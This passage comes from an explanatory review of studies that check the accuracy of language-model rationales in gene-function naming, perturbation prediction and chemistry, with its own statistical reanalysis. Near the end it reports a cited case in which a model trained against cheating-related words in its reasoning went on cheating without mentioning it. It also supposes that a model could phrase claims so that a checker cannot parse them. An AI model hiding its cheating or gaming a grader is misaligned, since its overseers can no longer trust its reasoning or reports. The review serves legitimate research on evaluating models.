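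Long sentences fail more often because they contain more facts that could be wrong, just as long rationales are less often free of errors. If each of GPT-4's sentences contained three facts, and each fact passed or failed independently, a sentence pass rate of 88% would mean that about 96% of the facts had support. A model could also improve its score just by writing shorter sentences.

In the first version of the study, Hu and colleagues applied the same rule to whole paragraphs. A reviewer checked 50 paragraphs, drawn at random from essays about 10 gene sets, and verified every statement in 39 of them (78%). Paragraphs are harder to pass than sentences because a single unverified statement fails the whole paragraph. If each sentence had an independent 88% chance of passing, only 77% of two-sentence paragraphs would pass. The essays also came from an earlier version of GPT-4 and covered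 different gene sets, so we can't tell from the two figures whether GPT-4 became more accurate.

The reviewer also judged that 44 of the 50 paragraphs supported the proposed name. Only 39 were fully verified, so at least five supported the name but contained something the reviewer could not confirm.

### Citations found after the essay

GPT-4 wrote the essays without citing any papers. Hu and colleagues built a second system, also based on GPT-4, to find references afterwards. This system picked out the genes and functions in each paragraph, searched PubMed for papers that mentioned both, and had GPT-4 read the titles and abstracts of the top three. GPT-4 kept a paper if it judged that the title or abstract supported at least one statement in the paragraph. A reader can use these references to help check a claim, but they are not GPT-4's sources for it.

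The system returned 489 citations for the 403 sentences. The reviewers found clear support in the title or abstract of 383 citations (78%) and none in the other 106. In the smaller check for the first version, 40 of 50 citations had support.

Some of the 106 papers may support the statement in their main text, which the reviewers did not systematically read. For instance, a gene might appear in a results table but not in the abstract. The 78% figure could therefore understate how useful the citations are. But the reviewers judged GPT-4 wrong about 22% of the papers it approved, and the missing main text does not excuse those mistakes, because GPT-4 had judged the same titles and abstracts by the same criterion.

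Biologists who read only abstracts can also overrate a citation. An abstract may state a finding more firmly than the paper's data justify, or leave out that the experiment used a different species or cell type.

A sound citation may support only part of a paragraph. In the essay about endosomes, the system attached three papers to the paragraph on renin. All three titles concern the renin-angiotensin system, but none mentions vesicular trafficking, the part that needed evidence. A reader could easily assume that the references cover the whole paragraph. The paragraph on another protein, WASHC3, has no references, although its main claim, that WASHC3 belongs to the WASH complex, is well established.

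### Accurate sentences without an answer key

The medical audits could compare rationales for right and wrong answers because each question had an official answer. The 20 gene sets came from experiments and had no established names, so readers cannot tell from the 88% figure whether accurate essays come with accurate names.

GPT-4 could describe every gene correctly and still choose a name that is too broad or fits only half the list, because a good name depends on what the genes have in common. *Enhancing gene set overrepresentation analysis with large language models* (2025) tested the prompt from Hu and colleagues on lists that combined two distinct gene sets. The models often failed to identify both functions, even with a hint that the list contained two sets.

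GPT-4's essay can also contain a false sentence when the name it proposes is reasonable. For another group of 16 proteins, GPT-4 proposed a name about cullin-RING ligases (CRLs), a family of tagging enzymes that includes WDTC1's. Hu and colleagues present this as a success because the essay connected all 16 proteins to the theme, while the most similar Gene Ontology term covered 8. But GPT-4 also wrote that four of the proteins, the WNK kinases, "do not directly interact with CRL complexes". This is false, because KLHL3, also in the group, binds WNK kinases and brings them to a CRL complex.

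Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 1,000 gene sets from the Gene Ontology, which curators had already named. GPT-4's name closely matched the curators' name for 60% of the sets and was a broader version of it for another 13%. The reviewers checked only essays about the experimental sets. If they had also checked some of the Gene Ontology essays, they could have compared the sentences supporting good names with those supporting bad ones.

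### GeneAgent's checks on its own claims

In *GeneAgent* (2025), Wang, Jin and colleagues at the US National Library of Medicine describe a system that automates part of this review. GeneAgent runs on a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and starts with the same prompt for a name and an essay. It turns the output into claims, such as that six listed genes take part in a signalling pathway, and looks up the genes in 18 biological databases. GPT-4 compares each claim with the retrieved entries and labels it supported, partially supported or refuted. GeneAgent checks and revises the name first, then the essay along with the revised name, and finally writes a corrected version of both.

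The researchers ran GeneAgent on 1,106 gene sets with known names, which produced 15,903 claims. All but 55 received a verification report. GeneAgent labelled 84% of claims supported. This isn't directly comparable with the 88% from the human review, because the verdicts are GPT-4's own and the two percentages count different units.

Of the 1,106 gene sets, 794 had at least one claim without full support and 312 (28%) had none. With about 14 claims per set and 84% of claims supported, only about 9% of sets would have had none if such claims occurred independently. They were therefore concentrated in some of the essays, though differences in essay length may explain part of the gap between 9% and 28%.

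Human annotators checked GeneAgent's verdicts on all 132 claims from 10 randomly chosen sets of interacting cancer proteins and judged 122 of them correct (92%). The sample had a far higher proportion of refuted claims than the full collection.

| GeneAgent's decision | All verified claims | Claims the annotators checked |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 84% | 67% (88) |
| Partially supported | 1% | 11% (15) |
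| Refuted | 8% | 21% (28) |
| No explicit decision | 7% | 1% (1) |

The annotators agreed on 124 of the 132 claims (94%), but much of that agreement could be due to chance because they judged most decisions correct. If two annotators each accepted 92% of the decisions, they would agree on 86% by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.57.

The annotators also had a narrower task than the biologists who searched PubMed, because they judged each decision against the evidence GeneAgent had retrieved. The 92% therefore measures how well GPT-4 interpreted that evidence, and a decision could count as correct even if the database entry was irrelevant or incomplete. Wang and colleagues found both problems when they examined some of GeneAgent's worst names. It had rejected an accurate name because the databases did not cover it, and had endorsed a poor one after using an unsuitable database. A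 claim marked "refuted" may therefore just be missing from the databases, like some of those marked "unverified" in the earlier review.

Because these gene sets had known names, Wang and colleagues could also test whether checking the claims led to better answers. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the average similarity to the curated name rose from 0.689 to 0.705 for Gene Ontology sets and from 0.708 to 0.761 for the cancer protein sets. The gains are modest, and better essays may not have caused them, since GeneAgent also checked the names directly. The researchers do not report whether names were worse when more of the original claims had failed.

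In a final test, two experts compared essays from GeneAgent and plain GPT-4 on seven gene sets from mouse melanoma cells, without knowing which system wrote each essay. They generally found GeneAgent's more relevant and comprehensive, though for one set they found neither satisfactory. Two of GeneAgent's names for the gene sets matched the reference names exactly, but those reference names came from KEGG, a pathway database that GeneAgent can consult. The researchers blocked access to the source databases in their Gene Ontology and MSigDB tests but don't mention doing so here, so GeneAgent may have looked the names up.

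## Checking explanations of gene perturbation predictions

The gene-function essays had no answer key, so nobody could compare the essays that supported right names with those that supported wrong ones. Experiments that disturb a single gene provide an answer key. Biologists can turn a gene down with CRISPR interference, which blocks the cell from copying the gene into RNA. They then measure the RNA of thousands of other genes and compare it with the RNA in untreated cells. For each pair of genes, the experiment shows whether gene B's RNA rises, falls or stays about the same after they turn down gene A.

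No lab can test every gene in every type of cell, so a model that predicted the results would save a lot of work. Language models answer with a rationale about what the two genes do and how one might affect the other.

A perturbation experiment can show that suppressing gene A changes gene B's expression, but not why. B's expression may fall because A's protein normally switches B on, because the cell is under stress, or because the cell has stopped dividing, and B's RNA count can be the same in each case. A reviewer has to judge the mechanism from published research, which doesn't cover most of the hundreds of millions of possible gene pairs.

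### Seventeen rationales from SynthPert

In *Enhancing Biological Reasoning in LLMs via Synthetic Reasoning Traces*, Phillips, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on explanations rather than on outcomes alone. They gave two genes, a cell type and the measured outcome to o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, and asked it to explain the outcome. Another language model graded the explanations, and the team trained only on the roughly 14,000 it graded "excellent". The resulting model, SynthPert, writes its reasoning before its answer.

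SynthPert predicted 89% of outcomes correctly for knockdowns it had not seen in training, compared with 52% for o4-mini. However, about 85% of the outcomes are "no change", so always predicting "no change" would score about 85%. SynthPert correctly identified 53% of the genes whose expression fell and only 14% of those whose expression rose.

The researchers randomly selected 7 correct and 10 incorrect predictions to audit. Domain experts judged every sentence of each rationale, and the rationale's score was the share of sentences judged correct. The average score was 0.92 for correct predictions and 0.76 for incorrect ones. If each rationale had six sentences, that would be about one false sentence for every two rationales when the prediction was correct, and about three when it was incorrect.

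Phillips and colleagues do not report how many experts took part, how often they agreed, how they checked the sentences, whether they knew which predictions were right, or how much the scores varied. They call the checking "extremely time-consuming", because a reviewer has to check every claim rather than just one prediction, but they do not say how many hours it took.

In one published example, a model correctly predicted that expression of RPL28, a ribosomal protein gene, falls when NCBP1 expression is reduced. NCBP1's protein binds new RNA and helps the cell process and export it. The experts rated six sentences of the model's rationale and found all six true.

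The published example of a wrong prediction concerns COA5, which mitochondria need to produce energy, and RPLP0, another ribosomal gene. SynthPert's rationale was that a cell short of energy would make fewer ribosomes. The experts marked three sentences of it true and one false, and left two unmarked. Phillips and colleagues report that SynthPert predicted no change in RPLP0 when it actually fell, but the rationale ends by explaining a decrease. Either SynthPert's answer contradicted its rationale or the researchers mislabelled the example.

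### What the experts marked as false

Phillips and colleagues also publish a marked-up training explanation by o4-mini about PFDN2, part of a complex that helps new proteins fold, and VDAC3, which encodes a protein in the outer membrane of mitochondria. The experts marked as false the claim that the folding complex does not directly regulate VDAC3's transcription. They marked as true the claim that no established pathway connects the loss of PFDN2 to a change in VDAC3's RNA.

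If no such pathway is established, it is unclear what evidence shows that the other statement is false. In their general comments, the researchers complain that when a gene was poorly studied, o4-mini treated a gap in the literature as proof that no link existed, when it should have stated this as an assumption. The experts may therefore have used "false" for overconfident statements as well as wrong ones. The biologists who checked GPT-4's gene essays would have called the overconfident ones unverified.

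The same explanation ends with the factual claim that CRISPR screens in these cells show no significant change in VDAC3, but the experts left it unmarked. The researchers had given o4-mini the outcome, and it presented that outcome as published evidence.

### How much a gap of 0.16 can show

The difference between 0.92 and 0.76 is large, but it comes from 17 rationales. How precise it is depends on the unreported spread of the scores. Suppose the standard deviation was 0.15 in both groups. The standard error of the difference is then

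0.15 × √(1/7 + 1/10) ≈ 0.074

and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.00 to 0.32. With a standard deviation of 0.20, it runs from −0.05 to 0.37 and includes zero.

Both assumptions are realistic. If the sentences in six-sentence rationales failed independently at the observed rates, the standard deviation would be about 0.15. Errors tend to cluster, which would make the standard deviation larger. These intervals are approximate because a score cannot exceed 1.

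At a standard deviation of 0.20, researchers would need about 25 rationales per group for 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of 0.16:

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20² / 0.16² ≈ 25

With groups of 7 and 10, the chance is only about one in three.

The way sentences were marked may also account for part of the gap. One of the six sentences marked true in the NCBP1 rationale restates the prediction that the loss of NCBP1 lowers RPL28's RNA. A reviewer who goes by the experiment has to mark such a sentence true when the prediction is right and false when it is wrong. If every rationale had six marked sentences, one of which restated the prediction, this would produce a gap of 1/6, or 0.17, even if the other sentences were equally accurate in both groups. The experts did not always mark such sentences, as they skipped the conclusion about RPLP0, so this probably explains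 only part of the gap. Measuring that part would require the sentence labels.

While reading the rationales, Phillips and colleagues also noticed that those for correct predictions tended to describe what the two genes do and how they might interact, while those for incorrect predictions relied more on the broad processes each gene belongs to, such as energy production or cell growth. They give no counts, so this is a hypothesis for a larger audit to test.

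Their explanation is that little may be known about one of the genes, which leaves the model with only broad database categories to reason from. This could also account for the gap in accuracy. If SynthPert predicts better and writes fewer false sentences when the genes are well studied, true sentences will accompany correct predictions even if the reasoning does not contribute to the predictions. To separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of how well studied the genes are, auditors would have to compare right and wrong predictions about equally well-studied genes.

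### Whether the training explanations had to be true

Phillips and colleagues write in their introduction that "reasoning structure, rather than factual accuracy, drives biological generalization". In their own audit, however, correct predictions came with more accurate rationales. Both can be true, because the claim is about the explanations SynthPert learned from and the audit is about the ones it wrote. A model might learn a useful way of reasoning from partly false examples and still predict better when it gets the facts right.

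But the experiments don't establish the claim. The same small model scored 52% when trained on outcomes alone, so the explanations clearly helped, but the researchers did not vary how accurate the explanations were. They also report no accuracy figure for the training explanations, which were selected by a model instructed to consider whether the biology was correct. A direct test would train one copy of the model on the original explanations and another on versions with the same structure but false facts. If both predicted equally well, structure would matter more than accuracy.

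### A reference mechanism for every answer

*PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a larger project, tries to score the reasons automatically. Its questions cover both gene perturbations and drugs, and many have a reference mechanism as well as a measured outcome. A reference mechanism is a chain of links from the perturbation to the affected gene, such as "drug inhibits protein A" and "protein A activates gene B". The links come from databases of known interactions.

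The researchers knew the experimental outcome when they chose the chains. Activation counts as +1 and inhibition as −1, and the product along the chain gives the expected direction of change. In the example above, (−1) × (+1) = −1, so gene B should fall. If it fell in the experiment, the chain could serve as a reference, but if it rose, they discarded the chain. For genes that did not change, they looked for a reason the signal would have no effect, such as inhibition of a gene that was already silent. A large network may contain many routes between two genes, some implying a rise and some a fall, so a chain can fit the outcome without being the actual cause.

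A biology expert then checked 160 randomly sampled references against the literature, half for drugs and half for genetic perturbations.

| Expert's finding | All 160 | Drugs (80) | Genetic (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism supported | 58.1% | 72.5% | 43.8% |
| Mechanism uncertain | 38.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| Mechanism unsupported | 3.1% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Evidence from the same cell type or context | 26.9% | 41.2% | 12.5% |

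The expert judged 93 mechanisms "supported" but recorded evidence for every required link in only 42 of them. That number might have been higher with more checking, because the review covered every link in only 100 of the chains. One person made all the judgements, so there is no measure of agreement between experts.

The uncertain cases affect accuracy more here than in the medical audits. Accuracy is 58% if they count as failures, 95% if they are left out, and 97% if they count as true. The expert found evidence contradicting only four mechanisms, so few of the references are known to be wrong. But for more than half of the genetic references, the literature doesn't show whether they are right.

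One published case shows why more reading may not help. Kim and colleagues asked models what the drug IN1451 does to the gene LZIC in myeloid cells, a type of immune cell. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, reasoned that the drug lowers the activity of the protein HIF1A, that HIF1A represses LZIC, and that LZIC therefore rises. A version the researchers had trained on their data reasoned that HIF1A supports LZIC, which therefore falls. LZIC did fall. For natural killer cells, where LZIC did not change, the trained model reasoned in much the same way but added that LZIC was already too low to fall noticeably.

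The fall in myeloid cells fits the trained model's account, but it would also fit a drug that acts on LZIC through another protein, without involving HIF1A. A biologist could test this by lowering HIF1A alone and measuring LZIC. If nobody has done this experiment, an honest reviewer can only answer "uncertain".

### Who made the 960 judgements

Kim and colleagues also report 960 judgements of explanations for 160 questions. Each question had six explanations, of which five came from language models or systems built on them and one was a deliberately corrupted reasoning chain. The evaluators knew the measured outcome but not the source of each explanation. They rated each explanation as supported (1), uncertain (0.5) or unsupported (0).

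The researchers attribute these ratings to "rule-based evaluators" but don't say whether these were programs or people following written rules. They mention a biology expert only for the audit of the references. Until they clarify this, it is safer to treat the 960 judgements as the output of an automated grader than as an expert audit.

The two trained models each averaged 0.869, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 0.769, and untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.569. The corrupted chains averaged 0.047, although the evaluators rated every one of them coherent. The evaluators could therefore detect seriously wrong biology in a coherent chain. These controls do not test whether they could also detect one subtly false link in an otherwise sound explanation, which is harder.

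The evaluators seem to have been more lenient than the expert. On the same scale, the expert's verdicts on the 160 references average 0.775. The trained models learned to reproduce such references, yet the evaluators scored the models' explanations higher than the expert scored the references. The two reviews may have used different criteria, and Kim and colleagues do not report how the rule-based evaluators rated the references.

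Evaluators knew the outcome, which may also have raised the scores of models that predicted it correctly. Qwen3-4B's individual links had about as much support as those of the trained models (0.728 compared with 0.741), but its overall rating was far lower, and it gave many more wrong answers. An evaluator who sees that a gene's expression fell is likely to reject an explanation of why it rose, even if most of the links are real.

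### Right answers with reasons scored wrong

A program scores the explanations for the full benchmark. Each model lists the links in its explanation, and the program marks the explanation correct if those links connect the perturbation to the affected gene and include at least half of the reference links. The program does not check the explanation's sentences or penalize extra false links.

Kim and colleagues ran their models with and without pathways in the prompt. They took these pathways from the same databases as the references but did not filter them to match the outcome. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for genes that rose, genes that fell and genes that did not change. Always answering "no change" would therefore score 33%. The last column gives a share of all outputs, averaged over ten test sets.

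| Trained model | Pathways in prompt | Balanced accuracy | Reference links recovered | Right answer, reason scored wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | No | 67.7% | 34.2% | 46.0% |
| Fine-tuned | Yes | 68.1% | 97.9% | 1.8% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | No | 69.5% | 39.2% | 42.4% |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | Yes | 70.4% | 97.9% | 0.8% |

When the prompt contained pathways, the models almost stopped giving right answers with reasons that were scored wrong, but their answers hardly improved. The simplest explanation is that the models copied the links. In a published example about the diabetes drug alogliptin, the prompt lists four links and the model's answer repeats all four. Untrained Qwen3-4B recovered 84% of the reference links when it had pathways, but its balanced accuracy was only 36%. On a subset of the questions, pathways also raised the recovery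 of reference links by OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Sol from 22.5% to 82.3%, while its accuracy went from 44.0% to 43.7%.

A reason scored as correct in this way also does not indicate that the answer is right. When the prompt included pathways, the program marked the reason correct for 98.4% of the 21,732 right answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning, and for 99.0% of its 7,745 wrong answers.

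The models may still have used the pathways. The fine-tuned model's accuracy rose to 79.2% when the prompt contained the reference mechanism, which the researchers had selected to fit the outcome. Similar accuracy can also hide many changed answers. In *CellChain*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models varying amounts of biological evidence and found that extra evidence could correct some answers and spoil others, with little net effect. In a more direct test, models chose which of two cell lines was more sensitive to a drug, using records of how each line had responded to other drugs. Accuracy was 13 percentage points higher on average with the correct records than with swapped ones, so the models did use this evidence to some extent.

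The 42% to 46% figure is no better a measure of false reasoning, because without pathways a model may describe a real mechanism that differs from the reference, and the program will mark it wrong. Graders that compare rationales with an expert's own reasoning face a similar problem.

A match also doesn't show that a reason is true. Even a model that reproduced every reference exactly would give a mechanism that the expert considered supported only 58% of the time, or 44% for genetic perturbations. A model also needs only half of the reference's links to pass, so the rest of its links can be false. The score therefore measures agreement with a database-derived explanation, including any errors in it.

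### Plausible rationales that do not distinguish perturbations

A rationale may make biological sense without helping to predict an experiment's result. In *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (June 2026), Yuan, Liu and colleagues asked six language models whether a given drug would change a given gene's activity in melanoma cells. They prompted the models to reason step by step from the drug's target to the gene. The gene's activity changed in 29% of the test cases, but Mistral 7B, a small open model, predicted a change in 92% of the cases it answered.

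The prompt's wording probably contributed, since it told models to focus on building a "positive mechanism". Some models didn't have this bias. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes 27% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini 17%.

Yuan and colleagues then compared the models with a simple calculation that ignores which drug is being tested. For each gene, it finds the share of 50 other drugs that changed the gene and uses that share as the predicted probability for every new drug. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a case where the gene changed scores higher than one where it did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calculation reached 0.990 over all cases because some genes respond to almost every drug and others to almost none. A model can therefore look very accurate just by learning which genes respond often.

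To remove this shortcut, the researchers compared different drugs acting on the same gene. The calculation then scores exactly 0.5, because it cannot distinguish between them. The six language models scored between 0.39 and 0.49, which is below chance. However, Yuan and colleagues multiply scores by the share of questions a model answered. Assuming they did so here too, dividing by that share gives 0.50 to 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

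They also tried giving the models results for related drugs on the same gene. This raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 0.492 to 0.556, but much of the gain came from answering more questions. Without the scaling, the score rose only from about 0.55 to 0.56.

No expert checked the rationales in this study, so it does not show how many of their claims were false. The predictions could have failed even if the claims were true. For example, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly predicted that gemfibrozil, a drug that lowers blood fats, would change the gene GADD45B. The prompt correctly described the drug as altering fat metabolism and the gene as responding to cellular stress. A model can connect those facts in a plausible story, but a similar story could fit almost any drug that might stress a cell, including the many that leave GADD45B unchanged.

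## Chemical claims checked against molecular structures

The biologist who checked the reference mechanisms in *PertReason* marked more than a third of them "uncertain" because published research did not settle them. Many chemical claims, by contrast, can be checked against a molecule's structure. If a model writes that aspirin contains a carboxylic acid, a program or anyone who can read aspirin's structure can check the claim.

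A molecular structure is a graph, a set of atoms joined by bonds. Chemists often write it as a line of text in a notation called SMILES, in which aspirin is `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. The letters are atoms (lower case in an aromatic ring), `=` is a double bond, parentheses enclose branches, the two 1s mark the atoms that bond to close the ring, and most hydrogens are omitted. A carboxylic acid group is a carbon atom with a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to a second oxygen that carries a hydrogen. RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, can search the graph for this arrangement, and in aspirin it finds the `C(=O)O` at the end of the SMILES. The `CC(=O)O` at the start looks similar, but its second oxygen bonds to the ring instead of to a hydrogen, so it is part of an ester.

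A person still has to write the search patterns, and some require judgement. Aspirin's acid group includes an oxygen with a hydrogen attached, so whether aspirin has a "hydroxyl group" depends on how strictly the pattern defines that term. The program then applies the same definitions to every claim.

### From a rationale to a fabricated claim

In *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) built such a checker and ran it on four open models. Three were trained for chemistry (Chem-R, ChemDFM-R and ether0), and the fourth was a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model. The four models have 8 to 24 billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Each answered 16,107 questions that asked it to draw a molecule from a description, describe a molecule, propose starting materials for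 a synthesis, or design or edit a molecule.

The checker uses a fixed list of terms and synonyms to find the functional groups (small arrangements of atoms, such as a carboxylic acid, that give a molecule much of its chemical character), ring systems and classes of molecule named in the rationale. It then searches for each one in the relevant structures. When the task is to draw a molecule from a description, the checker skips groups that the rationale mentions only as part of a precursor. A claim in this task has support if the group appears in the description, the model's predicted molecule or the reference molecule (the official answer). If the group appears in none of them, Li and colleagues count the claim as fabricated.

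For a rationale with *m* claims, let *g* be 1 for a claim with support and 0 for one without. The unsupported share is

*u* = 1 − (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₘ) / *m*

Li and colleagues calculate a fabrication score by multiplying *u* by 75 for this task and by 60 for the others. They add a similar penalty for fabricated claims about the class of molecule and cap the score at 100, so it is not a percentage of claims.

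Suppose the model is given a description of aspirin and correctly answers with aspirin, but its rationale mentions a benzene ring, a carboxylic acid, an ester and an amide. Aspirin has the first three but no amide, because amides contain nitrogen and aspirin does not. One of the four claims is unsupported, so *u* is 0.25 and the score is about 19. Li and colleagues report a similar real case, in which Chem-R drew exactly the right molecule after a rationale that wrongly included nitrogen atoms.

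### Right answers with invented groups

Chem-R drew exactly the right molecule for 41% of the 3,300 descriptions in the test set. In 13% of all its responses, the molecule was right but the rationale contained at least one fabricated claim, so about 31% of the right answers came with a fabrication. Li and colleagues also report that 35% of all rationales contained at least one fabricated claim, so about 22% of responses had both a wrong molecule and a fabrication.

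| Chem-R's answer | No fabricated claim found | At least one fabricated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 28% | 13% |
| Wrong | 37% | 22% |

The average fabrication score was 6.4 for right answers and 6.8 for wrong ones, and the correlation between the score and correctness was below 0.02 in absolute value. By contrast, Phillips and colleagues had found that SynthPert's correct predictions came with more accurate rationales.

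The table shows a slightly stronger link between fabricated claims and wrong answers than the scores do. About 37% of the wrong answers (22 in 59) had a fabricated claim, compared with 31% of the right ones. With 3,300 responses, this gap of about six percentage points is probably not due to chance, but it is too small to help a reader much. The chance that the molecule is wrong rises from 59% to 63% if the checker finds a fabrication, and falls to 57% if it finds none. In the Stanford audit of GPT-4's diagnoses, a flagged error more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer.

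The other tasks gave similar results. The correlation was −0.04 when the models described a molecule and −0.05 when they proposed starting materials. On the design and editing tasks, Chem-R was slightly more accurate when its rationale contained a fabrication.

### How a wrong answer can excuse a false claim

The way the checker counts support could hide part of a real link. A claim has two structures it could match when the answer is wrong, but only one when the answer is right, because the predicted molecule and the reference are then the same.

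If the model gives the same rationale about aspirin but answers with N-acetylanthranilic acid, which has an amide where aspirin has an ester, the score drops from 19 to 0. The ester in the reference supports the ester claim, and the amide in the prediction now supports the amide claim. The rationale therefore counts as error-free, even though the claim that the described molecule has an amide is still false and may have led to the wrong answer.

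Li and colleagues use this rule to find claims about groups that match neither the question nor any answer, because an imperfect reference cannot explain such claims. A claim that fits the model's own prediction is at least consistent with what the model then drew. The score therefore measures unexplained claims, a narrower category than false claims. An expert who checked the rationale against aspirin would mark the amide claim false in both cases.

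How much this matters depends on how often a claim fits only the mistaken prediction. If one in ten of the wrong-answer rationales now counted as clean contained such a claim, the share of wrong answers with a false claim would rise from 37% to about 44%, and the gap between right and wrong answers would double. Li and colleagues have released the claims and verdicts for every response, so someone could recheck the wrong answers against the description and reference alone.

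Some evidence suggests that the link would stay weak. When the task is to describe a molecule in text, the checker compares claims only with the molecule in the question, so a false claim cannot pass by matching a wrong answer. The correlation in that task was still only −0.04. However, its answers are graded by how closely their wording resembles a reference description. This measures correctness only roughly, which weakens any correlation.

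A second limitation is that the checker tests only some of a rationale's claims. If a model puts a methyl group on the wrong carbon of a ring, its answer is wrong, but every statement about which functional groups the molecule contains can still be true. The checker does not test claims about a group's position, how a reaction proceeds, or why one compound dissolves better than another. Li and colleagues have therefore shown only that fabricated functional groups are a poor predictor of whether Chem-R's answer is right. A chemist who checked every claim might find a stronger link between false claims and wrong answers.

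The checker may also sometimes be too strict. A model planning a synthesis might consider a reagent and then reject it. If the reagent has a group found in neither the target nor the proposed starting materials, the checker could count that as a fabrication even though the model's rationale contains nothing false. This might be one reason Chem-R's average fabrication score was 15.1 for planning syntheses, more than twice its score for drawing molecules from descriptions.

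### What the chemist checked

The study's only expert, an author with expertise in chemistry, checked whether the program had correctly extracted 257 of the claims, but did not check the chemistry. The author did not know which model had written each rationale or whether the program had labeled the claim fabricated. The author confirmed 249 extractions (96.9%, 95% confidence interval roughly 94% to 98%).

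This figure is the program's precision, the share of its extracted claims that were extracted correctly. It does not measure recall, the share of all the claims in the rationales that the program found. To measure recall, the chemist would have needed to read whole rationales and list every claim about structure, including those worded in ways the program does not recognise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this. If the program misses false claims, more than 31% of Chem-R's right answers could have a fabrication in their rationales.

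The eight misread claims could matter more than their number suggests. If a program reads "this molecule has no amine" as a claim that it has one, it will find no amine and label a true claim "fabricated". Suppose a fifth of the 257 claims, about 51, were labeled "fabricated". If all eight misreadings were among them, about one in six of those labels would be wrong. Li and colleagues don't report which labels the eight received, and because there was only one reviewer, there is again no measure of agreement.

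### Changing a claim to see whether the answer changes

If a model's rationale mentions a nitrogen atom that isn't in the molecule, but the model still draws the molecule correctly, it presumably did not rely on that claim. Li and colleagues tested whether models rely on the claims in their rationales. They took responses with correct answers, replaced the functional groups named in the rationales with wrong ones, and had the model write its answer again from the edited text. If the model had relied on the original claims, its answer should often change.

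The edit seldom made a right answer wrong. Of 4,950 answers that Chem-R had got right, 7% became wrong after the edit, compared with 2.3% after the names were replaced with synonyms, which doesn't change the meaning. Li and colleagues call these figures close, but with so many answers the difference is not chance, so the claims did affect some answers, perhaps one in twenty.

They then made the same kind of edit to the question itself and compared the two on 669 responses.

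| Edit | Chem-R's right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Wrong functional groups in the rationale | 5.1% (34 of 669) |
| Wrong functional group in the question | 41.3% (276 of 669) |

The range was 1% to 11% for edits to the rationale and 16% to 78% for edits to the question, across the three models and the task groups compared.

A description with an amide in place of an ester specifies a different molecule, so the model *should* change its answer. The 41.3% in the second row therefore shows that Chem-R responds to functional groups in the question, and that the edits were large enough to have an effect. The rationale did not have to meet the same standard, because after an edit to the rationale the model still had the correct description, and it was sensible to ignore the altered claim.

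In a more sensitive test, Li and colleagues changed one true claim in a rationale and measured how much less likely Chem-R became to write the correct answer. The average log-probability per token (a short piece of text) fell by 0.0007, compared with 0.20 when they changed the description instead. For a 30-token answer, changing the claim leaves the probability of the whole answer at about 98% of its original value, while changing the description cuts it to about 0.2%. Changing a claim had little effect whether the claim repeated the description or was one the model had inferred.

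However, when Li and colleagues replaced the whole rationale with one about another molecule, about 30% of the right answers changed, so something in the text besides the names of functional groups was helping.

Chem-R's answers depend partly on the SMILES in its rationales, where the model often drafts pieces of the molecule before giving the full answer. Li and colleagues took right answers whose rationales contained a draft and replaced the draft with a valid but wrong structure, leaving the prose unchanged. This made 11.4% of the answers wrong, compared with 5.7% when they changed the functional groups in the same responses. The effect was almost the same for drafts that did not already contain the complete answer. ChemDFM-R rarely writes SMILES in its rationales, so anything its answers draw on there is probably in the wording. Li and colleagues suggest names and positions, but their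 evidence is indirect.

So a rationale can be faithful in one part and not in another. Chem-R's drafts had some influence on its answers, but its sentences about functional groups had very little, which would explain why false sentences so often accompany right answers. A chemist would naturally read the functional-group sentences as the argument. Li and colleagues note that a chemist could take an invented group as evidence for an answer when the model never used it, though they did not test whether this leads anyone to a worse decision.

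### Training a model against the checker

Most reasoning models are trained with rewards for right answers, whether or not the rationale is true. Li and colleagues measured fabrication at several stages of Chem-R's development to see how such rewards affect it. The Llama model that Chem-R started from fabricated 34.7% of its claims. Training on worked chemical examples lowered the rate to 22.1%, and rewarding right answers then left it almost unchanged at 22.6%.

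They continued training Chem-R on 80,000 examples with a different reward. A right answer now earned credit for accuracy only if the checker found no fabricated claim in the rationale. The reward also gave credit for naming up to five groups that the checker could confirm, so the model could not score well by making no claims. The new model fabricated 4.3% of its claims, and its answers were no less accurate.

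Part of this improvement may be specific to the checker, because the same program provided the rewards and measured the result. Li and colleagues kept the test questions out of the training data, but the model could still have learned to phrase doubtful claims in ways the program cannot parse. A chemist could check for this by comparing rationales from before and after the training. Li and colleagues also trained only one model, once, and describe the result as a proof of concept.

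Their main warning is that the model may have learned to settle on a structure early and then describe it, which is an easy way to make true claims about functional groups. The share of responses in which the complete answer already appeared in the rationale rose from 14% to 22%. Because a claim also counts as supported if it fits the predicted molecule, this shortcut would work even when the prediction is wrong. It would reduce fabrications in the rationale without improving the reasoning.

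The editing tests fit this suspicion. Among correct answers with a SMILES draft, changing the functional groups in the rationale made 1.8% wrong after the new training, down from 5.7% before it. Changing the draft made 31.9% wrong, up from 11.4%. The comparison is loose because the two models got different sets of questions right, but it suggests that after the new training the statements about functional groups were true more often and, if anything, mattered less to the answer.

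Penalizing a model's written reasoning can also teach it to leave things out. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run in which terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while the share of cheating it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Five experts rating ether0's reasoning

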